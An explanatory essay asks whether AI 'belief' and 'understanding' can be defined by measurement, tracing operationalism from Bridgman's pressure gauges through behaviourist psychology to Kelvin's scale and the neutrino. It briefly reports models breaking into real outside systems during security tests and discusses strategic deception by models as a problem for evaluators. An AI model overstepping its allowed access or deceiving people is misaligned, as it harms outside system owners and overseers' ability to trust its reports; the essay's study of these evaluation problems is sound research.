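# Can claims that AI systems "believe" or "understand" be defined by measurement?

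## What is being asked when we ask how to measure belief or understanding in AI?

A language model is a computer program that continues text by calculating which words are likely to come next. These models now answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the people who work with them say that a model believes a claim or understands a subject, as they would say of a person. Critics reply that such talk is empty until someone says how to measure the belief or the understanding. The dispute is partly about AI and partly about an older question in the philosophy of science, whether a word needs a measuring procedure to mean anything.

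Suppose a programmer whose computer runs Linux asks a coding model for a script that tidies up a folder. The script comes back with backslashes in the file paths and a drive called C:, both Windows conventions. The programmer says, "It believes it's writing for Windows."

### The words in the claim

*Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) describes how a language model processes a prompt, the text that a user supplies. The program cuts the prompt into tokens, which may be words, punctuation marks or fragments ("unhappiness" becomes "un", "h" and "appiness"), and turns each token into a long list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then revise each list based on the text before it. The list for "bat" may start out with features of both the animal and the sports equipment, and lose the animal ones if "baseball" came earlier. The program uses the final lists to compute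 a probability for every possible next token, adds one token to the text, and repeats the process.

"Internal activity" means these intermediate numbers, which change with every prompt. The model's weights are a separate set of billions of numbers that training fixes in advance. Engineers can inspect all of these numbers, but they can't check the programmer's remark because they have no agreed rule for deciding, from the numbers or from the script, whether the word "believes" applies.

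Philosophers generally use "belief" for the attitude of taking something to be the case, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006). People can hold a belief without actively reflecting on it, such as the belief that there is a mug on the desk. A credence is a degree of belief expressed as a number. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) gives the example of a credence of 0.25 that it will rain today. A coding model with a credence of 0.95 in Windows might write the script above, while one with a credence of 0.6 might write something that runs on either system.

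A belief concerns a single claim, while understanding usually concerns a whole subject. Understanding also comes in degrees, since a person can see more or less of how the parts of a subject connect. Understanding a subject well doesn't rule out false beliefs involving it. For example, a model might understand Windows very well but wrongly believe that a particular computer runs it.

### What people want to conclude from it

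The programmer wants a working script. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) describe a similar case in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*. A user decides that Google's model Gemini "thinks" a project uses virtualenv when it actually uses poetry (both are tools for managing Python software). The user adds the correction to the prompt and tries again. If the next attempt is right, the attribution has helped the user fix the problem, and the user doesn't need to settle whether Gemini has a mind.

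A safety evaluator needs more than the programmer's quick check. Suppose the model had added, "This will run on your machine." If the model took the machine to be a Windows computer, the sentence is a mistake. If it took the machine to be running Linux, the sentence contradicts what the model believed and may be an attempt to mislead. The words are the same in both cases. Smith and colleagues define strategic deception as a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone else in order to bring about some outcome, and they argue that nobody can label an example as deceptive without making claims about the model's beliefs and goals. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) notes that intention and agency also depend on belief, but acknowledges that no theory of belief is universally accepted. The evaluator's claim must also hold up where the model's own statements may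 be unreliable, and the programmer's check is weakest in those cases.

Scientists want to know whether a single state causes the model to write the backslashes and the drive letter, and would also determine its answer if someone asked which operating system it was writing for, or whether these are separate habits learned from training text. If there is a single state, they could use it to predict what the model will do in situations nobody has tried. Developers have a further interest because, as Smolin and Wilder (2026) mention in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, training might shape beliefs directly instead of correcting outputs one at a time if beliefs drive behaviour.

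More neutral words make the dispute somewhat less heated. Chalmers notes that "model of the world", "goal" and "probability" carry fewer assumptions than "belief", "desire" and "credence", and that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees. Using these terms avoids an argument about minds, but the problem of measurement remains, because someone still has to say what shows that the coding model represents the machine as a Windows computer.

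### Three accounts of what the words mean

On the operational account, a test defines the word "believes", so saying that an AI system "believes it is writing for Windows" means only that it gives a particular result on that test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009) traces the general view to the physicist P. W. Bridgman, who in 1927 equated a concept with the operations that measure it.

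On the theoretical account, a theory gives the word its meaning, and tests provide evidence about whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theoretical Terms in Science* (2013) uses the example of "force", which gets its meaning from Newton's laws of motion together with laws about particular forces such as gravitation. For belief, the theory might be that agents act in ways that would achieve their goals if their beliefs were true. If we also assume that the model's goal is to write a working script, the backslashes would be evidence of a belief about Windows.

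On the functional account, a word like "belief" names whatever plays a certain role. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism states that what makes something a particular kind of mental state, such as a thought or a desire, is the part it plays in the system, whatever the system is made of. A belief about Windows would be any state that typically results from signs of Windows in the prompt and that, together with the goal of a working script, typically leads to Windows commands. This is compatible with the theoretical account, since a theory may specify the role.

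*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition from Ward and colleagues that is close to the operational account. An agent believes a claim if it acts as though it observes that the claim is true, and would act differently if it observed that the claim is false. To apply this to the script, an experimenter would add a file to the project that plainly identifies the operating system, once as Windows and once as Linux, and compare the resulting scripts with the original. If the original matches the Windows version and the Linux version differs, then by this definition the model believed it was writing for Windows. If the model writes the same script every time, perhaps because the task needs only commands that work everywhere, the experimenter cannot tell from its behaviour what it believes.

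*Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) defines belief functionally, as whatever guides the model as it responds, even if the model does not hold it to be true. Under this definition, a model that follows an instruction to pretend the machine runs Windows would seem to believe that it does. This is a drawback for an evaluator looking for lies, who would want to distinguish pretence from belief.

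### Three senses of "resists measurement"

Critics who say that AI belief resists measurement may mean that no test defines "belief." The programmer can ask the model which system it is writing for, look at the commands, or change the prompt and see what happens. Each result is evidence about whether the model believes it is writing for a particular system, but any of them can mislead, so none of them defines "believes."

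They may mean that no good test exists yet. Two investigations in 2026 show how this looks in practice. In July the company Anthropic reported that its Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests, apparently because they believed the targets were part of a simulation. Anthropic (2026), in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, withdrew that explanation in September, saying that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs solely from what Claude said it believed. For the new assessment its researchers drew on four kinds of evidence, all imperfect:

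- The model's written reasoning, which can leave things out.
- Its answers to follow-up questions, which shifted with the wording of the question.
- Tools that translate internal activity into words, which can produce descriptions that are wrong.
- Reruns from edited records of the incidents, which cannot fully reproduce the original conditions.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar difficulty with a separate incident. Its *Incident Report* (2026) said the institute could not yet be certain when the agent understood that its actions were real, or how far the agent believed it was in a fictional test. Both organisations treated these questions as open to further investigation.

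Critics may instead mean that no possible evidence would bear on the claim. For example, nothing could count for or against the claim that the coding model believes it is writing for Windows if that belief could never show in its scripts, answers, reactions to changed prompts or internal activity. People who hold that belief requires consciousness may face the same problem if nothing could ever show whether a machine is conscious.

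Real cases are often harder to classify. Smith and colleagues suggest that claims about what current models believe may be "underdetermined", meaning that the evidence fits several attributions equally well. One reason is that different combinations of belief and goal can explain the same behavior. A model might write the faulty script because it believes the machine runs Windows and wants to help, or because it believes the machine runs Linux and wants the script to fail. Observers can usually assume an animal's goal (food, safety, a mate) and infer its belief from there, but with language models they are unsure of both. More experiments could distinguish between these two explanations of the script, so the problem here seems to be the lack of a good test.

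Smith and colleagues also describe an indeterminacy that more testing might never remove. A man who has left his keycard at home believes that it is at home, but there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in the bedroom or on some flat surface. They conclude that a belief can be specified only so finely, and they explicitly reject the idea that beliefs are meaningless. That seems right, because the man will look for the card at home and not at the office, which is enough evidence that he believes it is at home.

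The charge of emptiness is persuasive mostly because it conflates these senses. The lack of a test that defines "belief" makes the word empty only if the operational account is correct. If there is no good test yet, we should be cautious about particular claims and design better experiments. The claim would be beyond the reach of science on all three accounts only if there could be no evidence for or against it.

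### Two systems that predict how far things fall

A similar confusion affects claims about understanding. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) reviews how philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists use the word, and illustrates the problem with two imaginary systems. Each receives a number of seconds and predicts how far an object will fall in that time.

LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances fallen for a finite list of times and returns the entry for the time it is given. EQUATION calculates the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, about 9.8 metres per second squared, and t is the time. For two seconds it gives 19.6 metres. The formula leaves out air resistance, which slows real objects, while the observed distances in the table include its effect. On the same test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and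 EQUATION gets 76%.

Two scientists accept all of this but disagree about which system understands falling objects more deeply. Dr Benchmark picks LOOK-UP because he thinks performance on the test is at least part of what understanding is. Dr Decode picks EQUATION because she thinks that the score is only indirect evidence of understanding and that the formula captures something about why the distances are what they are. They already agree about the scores, so running the test again would not settle their disagreement, which is about whether performance *constitutes* understanding or is *evidence* of it.

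Chen and colleagues sort existing views into two families. On model-based accounts, understanding lies in a system's internal representations, its algorithms, or a "world model" that preserves the structure of the thing it represents. For example, EQUATION contains an explicit relation between time and distance, and LOOK-UP does not. On ability-based accounts, understanding lies in what a system can do.

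An ability-based account need not side with Dr Benchmark. Suppose both systems are asked about 1.5 seconds, a time for which the table has no entry. EQUATION answers 11.0 metres and LOOK-UP has no answer. If the ability in question includes handling new cases, EQUATION has more of it. The operational account therefore fails in its plainest form, which equates understanding with a score on one fixed test. Chen and colleagues observe that AI researchers rarely hold this view in practice, since they use benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) to draw conclusions about abilities that extend beyond the questions. No finite test defines such an open-ended ability, so even a view concerned only with behaviour can end up with a term that cannot be defined by measurement in this way.

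Both families have difficulties. Someone who credits EQUATION with an ability has to say how far that ability extends, and success with objects falling in a vacuum does not show whether it extends to a feather in air. Scores can also mislead, because models may fit a popular benchmark closely but do poorly on slightly different questions. Defenders of model-based accounts have to say which internal properties matter and how to detect them, and detecting them often relies on performance or correlations after all. An internal property also seems insufficient if it does not affect what the system does. Few people would say that a student understands Newton's law of gravitation if she regularly misapplies it, even if a scan showed that her brain encoded the law.

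Some accounts combine the two. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) holds that understanding requires an adequate internal model that tracks real regularities, stable principles that link the model to the thing understood, and reliable prediction as a result. Freeborn argues that current systems often meet this standard but fall short of the ideal of scientific understanding, partly because what they grasp is only weakly unified.

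Chen and colleagues add two optional requirements, causal history and subjective experience, that can be combined with either family. To illustrate the first, suppose an AI therapist has learned about a patient called Alex, but would be in exactly the same internal state if it had talked to a different, similar Alex. Its contents and abilities fit both patients equally well, so anyone inclined to say that it understands only the Alex it met is giving weight to history. This requirement complicates the verdict on the falling objects, because LOOK-UP's table may be directly connected to real measurements, while EQUATION's origins are left unstated in the example. A mother might have the second requirement, subjective experience, in mind when she tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not yet know what love is.

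The review also recommends saying which system and which subject a claim is about. "The coding model" could mean language models in general, one trained model, that model with access to the programmer's files, or the model and the programmer working together. A model with access to the files could look up the operating system before writing any code. "Understands Windows" could mean understanding file paths, security settings or the whole operating system.

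These distinctions affect what a test can show. Examiners treat a high score on the bar exam as good evidence that a law graduate understands the law, because in people the score tends to go with relevant knowledge, experience and the ability to handle new cases. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, scored in the top tenth of test takers. Chen and colleagues point out that its score reflects no experience of legal practice and may not reflect the ability to generalise that the exam measures in humans, so inferring understanding from a language model's score needs separate justification.

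## Can a method of measurement be the whole meaning of a concept?

The operational account of belief descends from a proposal about physics that Bridgman made in 1927. The proposal grew partly out of a problem in his laboratory at Harvard. He was squeezing materials so hard that existing pressure gauges failed, and he had to work out what "pressure" meant where nobody could measure it.

### Gauges, clocks and rulers

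When Bridgman began this work, around 1905, the practical limit on pressure was about 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, roughly 3,000 times ordinary air pressure. He later reached 100,000, and in a few cases more than 400,000, according to Lindh's *Award ceremony speech* (1946) for Bridgman's Nobel Prize.

Bridgman needed new gauges to measure new pressures, and he had to relate each one to something he already trusted. *Percy Williams Bridgman* (Kemble and Birch, 1970) describes how he did this in 1911. One gauge balanced the fluid's push on a piston against a known force, so the pressure was the force divided by the piston's area. A more convenient gauge used a wire of manganin, an alloy whose electrical resistance changes in direct proportion to pressure. An earlier experimenter had confirmed this relationship only up to about 4,200 atmospheres. Bridgman compared the wire with a new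 piston gauge and found that the relationship held to at least 12,000 kilograms per square centimetre. Without that comparison, he would have had no good reason to treat the wire's resistance as a measure of pressure in the higher range.

His other motive came from Albert Einstein's special theory of relativity, which Bridgman first studied seriously in 1914, when he had to take over two advanced courses. Suppose lightning strikes both ends of a moving train, leaving marks on the train and on the track. Einstein's rule for deciding whether the strikes were simultaneous is to stand midway between the marks and see whether the two flashes arrive together. For someone on the ground midway between the marks on the track, they do, so the strikes were simultaneous. A passenger in the middle of the train is moving towards the front flash and meets it first. She is also midway between the marks on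 the train, and light travels at the same speed for both observers, so she is equally right to conclude, by the same rule, that the front strike came earlier.

Physicists before Einstein had treated simultaneity as a fact about the two events alone. In *The Logic of Modern Physics*, Bridgman (1927) argued that they would have left room for Einstein's discovery if they had asked how anyone tells that distant events are simultaneous. He proposed defining concepts by operations: "we mean by any concept nothing more than a set of operations". Newton had written of an absolute time that flows evenly regardless of anything external. Bridgman called absolute time meaningless, a stronger charge than saying it does not exist, because every way of measuring time is relative to some clock or observer.

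He worked the idea out most fully for length. To measure a house, a person lays a rod end to end along the wall and counts. To measure the distance to a tree across a valley, a surveyor marks out a baseline, sights the tree from each end and measures the angles. If the baseline is 100 metres and both angles are 80 degrees, trigonometry puts the tree about 288 metres from either end. The surveyor never lays a rod along that line, and the answer depends on light travelling straight and on the angles of a triangle adding up to 180 degrees.

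Astronomers can measure the distance to the moon by timing a light signal there and back. A signal to a star 100,000 light years away would take 200,000 years to return, so they rely on rougher inferences, for example from the usual brightness of stars with a similar spectrum. Bridgman thought that giving such a star's distance was "an entire different kind of thing" from saying that a goal post is 100 metres away. A similar problem arose with very small things. Physicists calculated the diameter of an electron by solving the equations of electricity and magnetism, so they could not use that figure to check whether the equations hold at that scale.

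Bridgman concluded that, strictly speaking, different operations define different concepts, and each should have its own name. He allowed physicists to keep the single word "length" for convenience, as long as the operations give the same result wherever both can be carried out.

A moving street car shows why he worried. One way to measure its length is to climb aboard with a metre stick. In another, which Einstein used, observers on the ground with synchronised clocks mark where the front and back are at the same moment, then measure the distance between the marks. At ordinary speeds the results agree. But at 60% of the speed of light, a car that measures 10 metres on board would measure 8 metres from the ground, so it would have been wrong to assume that the two procedures must always measure the same thing.

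### Psychologists adopt the idea

Psychologists embraced Bridgman's proposal more eagerly than physicists did. In 1923, before Bridgman's book appeared, the Harvard psychologist Edwin Boring had already written that "intelligence is what the tests test" (Green 1992, *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts*). In 1935, Boring's student Stanley Smith Stevens proposed a programme for psychologists to define all their concepts, including "experience" and "sensation", by public, repeatable operations.

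Stevens held that every operation reduces to discrimination, the ability to tell one thing from another. On this view, a study of colour vision measures which colours a person can tell apart, and the private sensation of colour is not part of the science. In *Psychological operationisms at Harvard*, Verhaegh compares such a study to testing a digital kitchen scale by adding flour little by little. Stevens also thought discrimination could settle disputes. If two observers cannot agree whether a man is angry, they may agree that his behaviour is violent, or at least that it is swift and sudden.

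Edward Tolman, who studied rats at Berkeley, used the time since an animal's last feeding as an operational definition of hunger. He also counted how often a hungry rat would cross an electrified grid to reach food. Green reports that the crossings increased for the first 48 hours without food, stayed level until about 96 hours, and then fell. So after 48 hours the rats were still getting hungrier if hunger is defined by the time since feeding, but not if it is defined by the number of crossings.

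Green calls the second conclusion nonsense and offers the simpler explanation that the rats had reached the limit of their running ability and were then growing weak. A strict follower of Bridgman could reply that clock-hunger and grid-hunger are different concepts and need not agree. But Tolman wanted to use both procedures to learn about a state of the rat that helped to explain its behaviour, and he did not deny that hunger was also a feeling. Green therefore argues that Tolman reversed Bridgman's proposal by using operations to make hidden entities respectable, when Bridgman had offered operations as replacements for them.

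Bridgman wanted little to do with this movement, and by 1936 he was saying privately that he had washed his hands of Stevens. One disagreement was over whether measurement is public. Psychologists liked operations because anyone could observe them, but Bridgman held that the checking and judging in any measurement happen in one person's experience, and that another person's report is no substitute. At a symposium in 1945, he objected to treating the pain of a toothache as equivalent to the sufferer's wincing and moaning.

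Bridgman also disliked seeing his advice become a doctrine. He had meant to recommend an attitude, and Verhaegh points out that he had warned in the 1927 book that concepts are too hazy for clean-cut logical analysis. In 1953 he told another symposium, "I feel that I have created a Frankenstein". He was partly responsible, because he had written the sentence equating concepts with operations, which he conceded in 1938 was "obviously going too far when taken out of context".

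### Could a test be wrong?

The philosopher of science Donald Gillies raised a basic difficulty in 1972, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes in its entry on operationalism. If a method of measurement defines a concept, nobody can sensibly ask whether the method is valid, because it measures the concept correctly by definition. Yet psychologists often ask this question about their tests, under the name of construct validity.

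Bridgman's own work is a good test of the objection. He needed a fixed point for his pressure scale, much as a thermometer maker uses the freezing point of water, and he chose the pressure at which mercury melts at 0°C. His 1911 observations gave 7,640 kilograms per square centimetre. Kemble and Birch report that a team with much more elaborate apparatus got 7,715.6 in 1963, which suggests that Bridgman's figure was about 1% too low. If his procedure had defined pressure, his figure could not have been too low, and the later team would have measured a different quantity.

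A defender could accurately say that both teams carried out the same kind of operation and the later one did it better, but this requires a standard of "better". Green makes this point about clocks. Most people would say that a digital watch keeps better time than a spring-driven one, which makes sense only if there is a correct time that each watch can match or miss. For pressure, the standard comes from the idea of force spread over an area. Experimenters use that idea to work out what to correct for, such as friction or a change in the piston's size. The idea is part of what "pressure" means, and it doesn't come from any single gauge.

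In 1945 the symposium's organisers asked how anyone could speak of improving an intelligence test if the test defined intelligence. Bridgman replied that a first definition only begins a process of "spiral approximation". This seems a sensible account of how scientists work, but an approximation has to be an approximation of something, so the reply supports most of Gillies's point.

### One concept or many?

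The philosopher Carl Hempel objected in 1966 that a separate concept for every operation would fragment science into endless concepts of length and of temperature, while scientists look for simple laws that connect many kinds of observation. Michigan Tech's *Operationism*, a set of teaching notes on Hempel, adds that scientists often revise their measuring procedures in light of the laws they discover. They could not do that if the procedures had fixed the meanings of their concepts in advance.

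Wilson's *A Note on Operationism* describes how physicists introduced a thermometer that uses the electrical resistance of platinum because a mercury thermometer cannot work everywhere. If the two instruments define different concepts, it is hard to explain why they agree. L. J. Russell argued in 1928 that, on Bridgman's view, a match between two ways of measuring length would mean no more than a thermometer in someone's mouth and a ruler across their chest both reading 37.

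Bridgman could reply that we have to demonstrate that two quantities are the same. Agreement in the range where both methods work is some evidence, but the methods may give different results elsewhere, as they do for the fast street car. But that case also supports Hempel, because relativity connects the two lengths. The length measured from the ground equals the length measured on board multiplied by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the car's speed and c is the speed of light. Physicists can keep the procedures distinct and still explain how the results are related, which they could not do with a list of unconnected concepts.

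A concept can sometimes be coherent without a theory. In his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Hasok Chang gives the example of Josiah Wedgwood, an eighteenth-century potter whose kilns were hot enough to vaporise mercury and melt glass. Wedgwood noticed that clay shrinks at such temperatures and based a temperature scale on the shrinkage. When he later converted the scale to Fahrenheit, the temperature of his air-furnace came to 21,877 degrees.

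The chemist John Frederic Daniell found some of Wedgwood's numbers impossible to believe. On Wedgwood's scale, silver melted at about four and a half times the temperature of red heat, yet anyone who worked with silver crucibles knew that silver melts very soon after it glows bright red, without much more fuel or air. Daniell relied on ordinary knowledge about fires, fuel and melting, and needed no rival thermometer or developed theory of heat. That knowledge had already given "temperature" a meaning in the kiln before anyone could measure it there reliably. Chang concludes that practical operations can link a concept to a new range even when they are not measurements.

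### What counts as an operation?

Henry Margenau, a physicist at Yale, argued in 1953 that Bridgman's view was either too narrow or trivial. It is too narrow if only laboratory procedures count as operations, because the surveyor's trigonometry takes place on paper and even counting how many times a rod fits along a wall is partly mental. If mental and paper operations also count, the view excludes almost nothing. A physicist who writes Newton's absolute time into an equation and solves it has performed an operation on paper, so the view might allow the concept that Bridgman most wanted to remove.

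Bridgman accepted all these kinds of operation but preferred the ones that use instruments, and he never gave a convincing reason for this preference. He admitted in the same year that he had no analysis of what makes an operation suitable. He also allowed concepts that connect with operations only indirectly, such as the stress inside a solid body, which makes his view hard to distinguish from those of his critics. Psychologists' experiments also depend on spoken instructions and answers, so it was hard for them to accept those as operations while rejecting people's reports of their own mental states as unscientific.

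### Definitions for the time being

In the philosopher Uljana Feest's more modest reading, the psychologists were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts" by saying which observations they took as signs of what they were studying. Tolman's feeding clock fits this description. He needed a way to control his rats' hunger before he could run an experiment, and he could replace the clock if a better indicator turned up.

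Such definitions are most useful when researchers do not yet understand their subject. Feest gave the example of implicit memory in an interview with Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Researchers first identified implicit memory as the kind of memory that shows up in priming, where an earlier encounter with something affects a person's later response even if they do not consciously recall the encounter. This gave them something definite to investigate while leaving them free to discover that priming was an imperfect guide to implicit memory.

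This reading avoids Gillies's objection because it allows a temporary indicator to turn out to be a bad one, and Hempel's because it allows several indicators to serve one concept. But it no longer treats the method of measurement as the whole meaning. *Operationism again*, a reply to Bridgman's later defenders, insists that several measurements can share a concept only if the concept is in some way "apart from" them. Green goes further and says that definitions of this kind are just indirect measurements, which scientists had before Bridgman. He is right about the theory of meaning, but he seems to undervalue the practice, because a researcher who has to state which observations will count can discover that a colleague was using the same word for something else.

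### Carrying human tests over to AI

Bridgman's advice about new domains survives these objections, and it applies to tests that psychologists and examiners designed for people. When someone gives such a test to a language model, the questions may stay the same, but the thing being tested changes. Bridgman raised a similar problem about boarding the moving street car with a metre stick. He asked whether it might now matter how the measurer jumps on or what the stick is made of, and held that only experiment could settle the question. Details that examiners can usually ignore with people may likewise matter for a model, such as small changes in wording or whether the questions appeared in its training text.

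In the earlier example, a coding model wrote a Windows script for a Linux computer. A person who believes that a computer runs Windows will usually say so when asked, write Windows commands for it, and change both the answer and the commands after seeing clear evidence that it runs Linux. In people, these signs occur together often enough that the word "belief" covers them all. We can't assume that they also occur together in the model, but an experimenter can test whether they do.

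If the signs agree across many varied cases, that is a reason to extend the word to the model, at least within the range tested. If the model keeps answering "Linux" while writing backslashes, it would be clearer to report separately what it states and what it acts on until someone can explain the difference. A mismatch would not prove that the model has no belief, just as the tired rats did not prove that starvation cures hunger. Bridgman described statements about untested regions as "conventionalised extrapolation", which people will inevitably make and later experiments have to justify. Inferring from GPT-4's bar exam score that it understands the law would be such an extrapolation.

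## How can ideal limits and undetected entities be meaningful?

Length, pressure and hunger all have measuring procedures, and the trouble with operationalism in those cases was that a procedure is not the whole of the meaning. Physicists also use words that no procedure defines at all. Some concern an ideal limit, a condition that real things approach but never reach, such as a perfectly reversible engine. Others name an undetected entity, something that exists according to a theory but that nobody has yet detected. Critics of operationalism use such words in a short argument:

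1. Successful science uses terms that no operation defines.
2. Those terms are meaningful.
3. Therefore, a term can be meaningful without an operational definition.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so an operationalist has to reject one of them. Rejecting the first requires a defining operation for every such term, while rejecting the second requires treating the terms as calculating devices that help with predictions but describe nothing.

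### A temperature scale based on an impossible engine

A mercury thermometer and an air thermometer that give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water give slightly different readings in between, because mercury and air expand differently. In 1848 William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed a scale that would not depend on any particular substance, and by 1854 he had given it its modern form.

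Kelvin based the scale on heat engines, which take in heat from something hot, turn part of it into work and release the rest to something cold. The French engineer Sadi Carnot had argued in 1824 that no engine working between two given temperatures can be more efficient than a reversible one, which could run backwards and restore everything to its starting state. In the modern version of the argument, a more efficient engine could drive a reversible one backwards, and the pair would move heat from cold to hot with nothing else powering them, which never happens. So all reversible engines working between the same two temperatures must be equally efficient, whether they run on steam, air or anything else.

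Kelvin could therefore define the ratio of two temperatures as the ratio of the heat a reversible engine releases to the heat it takes in. The engine's efficiency is then 1 − Tc/Th, where Tc is the colder temperature and Th the hotter. A reversible engine running between boiling water at 373.15 kelvins and melting ice at 273.15 would have an efficiency of 26.8%, so for every 1,000 joules of heat it took in, it would do 268 joules of work and release 732 as heat.

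Nobody can build this engine. It would have to run without friction, and heat would have to flow in and out with no temperature difference to drive it, so each stroke would take forever. If "absolute temperature" meant the result of running such an engine, nothing would have an absolute temperature.

In practice, experimenters approximate Kelvin's scale with gas thermometers. They seal gas in a bulb of fixed volume and measure its pressure in melting ice and then in steam. The pressure rises by a factor of about 1.366, but the exact figure depends slightly on which gas is in the bulb and how much of it, because real molecules take up room and attract one another. So they remove some of the gas, measure again, and plot the factor against the pressure. Whether the gas is hydrogen, helium or nitrogen, the factor approaches the same value, about 1.3661, as the pressure approaches zero. If the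 steam is 100 degrees hotter than the ice, the ice must be at 100 ÷ 0.3661, or about 273.15 degrees above absolute zero.

Nobody takes a reading at zero pressure, because the bulb would be empty. A defender of operationalism could reply that extending the line is one of the paper-and-pencil operations Bridgman allowed. But people can extend a line through any set of points. This one leads to Kelvin's temperature because of a theoretical result about an ideal gas, whose molecules would take up no room and would not attract one another. In a reversible engine, such a gas would release and take in heat in the same ratio as its pressures in the bulb.

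The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on theoretical terms notes that virtually every method of measuring temperature relies on some law of thermodynamics. It also describes a puzzle that Joseph Sneed raised in 1971. An experimenter has to know the temperatures to check the gas law, but has to use that law or another like it to find them. The puzzle is serious for anyone who thinks scientists must fix what "temperature" refers to before they test laws about it, but less serious if the laws help to fix what the word refers to.

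The definition of the kelvin has also moved away from any particular procedure. From 1954, the kelvin was 1/273.16 of the temperature at which ice, liquid water and water vapour coexist, a state that a laboratory can prepare in a sealed glass cell. Since May 2019, the definition has instead fixed the value of the Boltzmann constant, which relates temperature to the energy of molecular motion, at 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. The definition does not specify an instrument, and a laboratory can measure either the speed of sound in argon or the electrical noise in a resistor, because physical theory connects both to that energy.

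### Looking for the neutrino

In beta decay, an atomic nucleus emits an electron and becomes a different element. The nuclei before and after differ by a fixed amount of energy, so physicists expected every electron from a given kind of nucleus to have the same energy. Instead, the energies ranged from almost nothing up to a maximum, which was about 1.05 million electronvolts for one radioactive form of bismuth. In 1927 Charles Ellis and William Wooster put a sample of it in a device that also captured any energy the electrons lost on their way out. They measured only about 0.35 million electronvolts per decay, so on average two-thirds of the expected energy was missing.

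Niels Bohr was willing to consider that energy is not conserved in individual decays. In December 1930, Wolfgang Pauli suggested instead, in a letter to physicists meeting in Tübingen, that an unseen particle with no electric charge carries off the missing energy. Enrico Fermi called it the neutrino and, by 1934, had developed a theory in which a neutron turns into a proton, creating an electron and a neutrino.

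That year Hans Bethe and Rudolf Peierls calculated that a neutrino could travel through about 10¹⁶ kilometres of solid material, roughly a thousand light years, without interacting. They concluded that there was no practical way to observe one. If the word "neutrino" had needed a detection procedure to mean anything, their conclusion would have been meaningless.

Nuclear reactors later made detection possible by producing neutrinos in enormous numbers. In 1956 Clyde Cowan and Frederick Reines placed tanks of water containing dissolved cadmium near a reactor in South Carolina, where more than ten trillion neutrinos crossed each square centimetre every second. According to the theory, a neutrino (strictly, an antineutrino) would occasionally hit a proton in the water and produce a neutron and a positron, the electron's positively charged counterpart. The positron would almost immediately meet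 an electron, and the two would turn into gamma rays. A few microseconds later, a cadmium nucleus would absorb the neutron and give off more gamma rays. Cowan and Reines looked for this pair of signals and found about three an hour that they could attribute to the reactor.

Cowan and Reines had to know what a neutrino was supposed to do before they could design the tanks, so their experiment cannot have given the word its meaning. Before they detected the particle in 1956, the neutrino hypothesis already explained both the missing energy in beta decay and why the electrons' energies stop at a sharp maximum. If a neutrino takes whatever energy the electron does not, there has to be a maximum, equal to the energy difference between the nuclei. If energy were conserved only on average, as Bohr had suggested, there would be no obvious reason for one. Pauli was using this contrast to argue against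 Bohr by 1933.

Other entities have also gone from being theoretical to being observed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Reconstruction of Scientific Theories* quotes the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's remark that "virus" and "molecule" were once theoretical terms. The physicist Ernst Mach had so little faith in the molecule that he called it a "valueless image".

### What Bridgman accepted

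Bridgman accepted the concept of stress inside a solid, which is the force per unit area that one part of the material exerts on the part next to it. Engineers cannot put a gauge inside a steel beam without cutting into the steel and changing the stress there. They usually measure the load on the beam and how its surface deforms, then calculate the internal stress from the laws of elasticity.

Bridgman also accepted the wave function, the mathematical object that quantum theory uses to describe the state of a system such as an electron. Physicists use it to calculate the probability of each possible measurement result. No single measurement reveals the wave function of a single electron. Two wave functions can also differ by an overall factor, called a phase, that does not affect any probability.

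Bridgman was less accommodating about general relativity, in which Einstein described gravity as the curvature of space and time. In 1927 he doubted that curvature was close enough to physical experience to serve as an ultimate explanation. In 1949 he accused Einstein of bringing back the uncritical habits that special relativity had exposed. Einstein replied that a physical theory does not need all its assertions to be "independently interpreted and 'tested' 'operationally'". For example, astronomers can test general relativity by measuring how much the sun bends starlight, even though they have no separate operation for every quantity in the equations.

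The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on operationalism shows that the disagreement eventually became small. At the 1953 symposium, Bridgman said that the operational view would not place "the slightest restriction on the freedom of the theoretical physicist". He asked only that the theoretical system connect with operations somewhere. The physicist R. B. Lindsay pointed out that this was Einstein's position. An operationalist who still rejects one of the premises must therefore be stricter than Bridgman was.

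### Definitions that leave something open

If no operation defines "temperature" or "neutrino", their meaning must come from somewhere else. Carnap worked on this problem for almost forty years. In 1928 he hoped to translate every scientific statement into statements about elementary experiences, but by the mid-1930s he no longer thought every scientific term needed an explicit definition, partly because of words like "soluble".

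Suppose we define "soluble" as "dissolves whenever it is in water." In standard logic, a "whenever" statement is true if the occasion never arises, so a wooden match that never gets wet would count as soluble. Carnap, in *Testability and Meaning* (1936–37), proposed a weaker rule: if a thing is in water, then it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This leaves open whether the dry match is soluble. Scientists can extend the word to more cases by adding rules as they discover new tests.

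Carnap's rule also implies that anything that dissolves once will dissolve every other time it is in water. This prediction could be false, so even a rule for testing something as simple as "soluble" includes a claim about the world.

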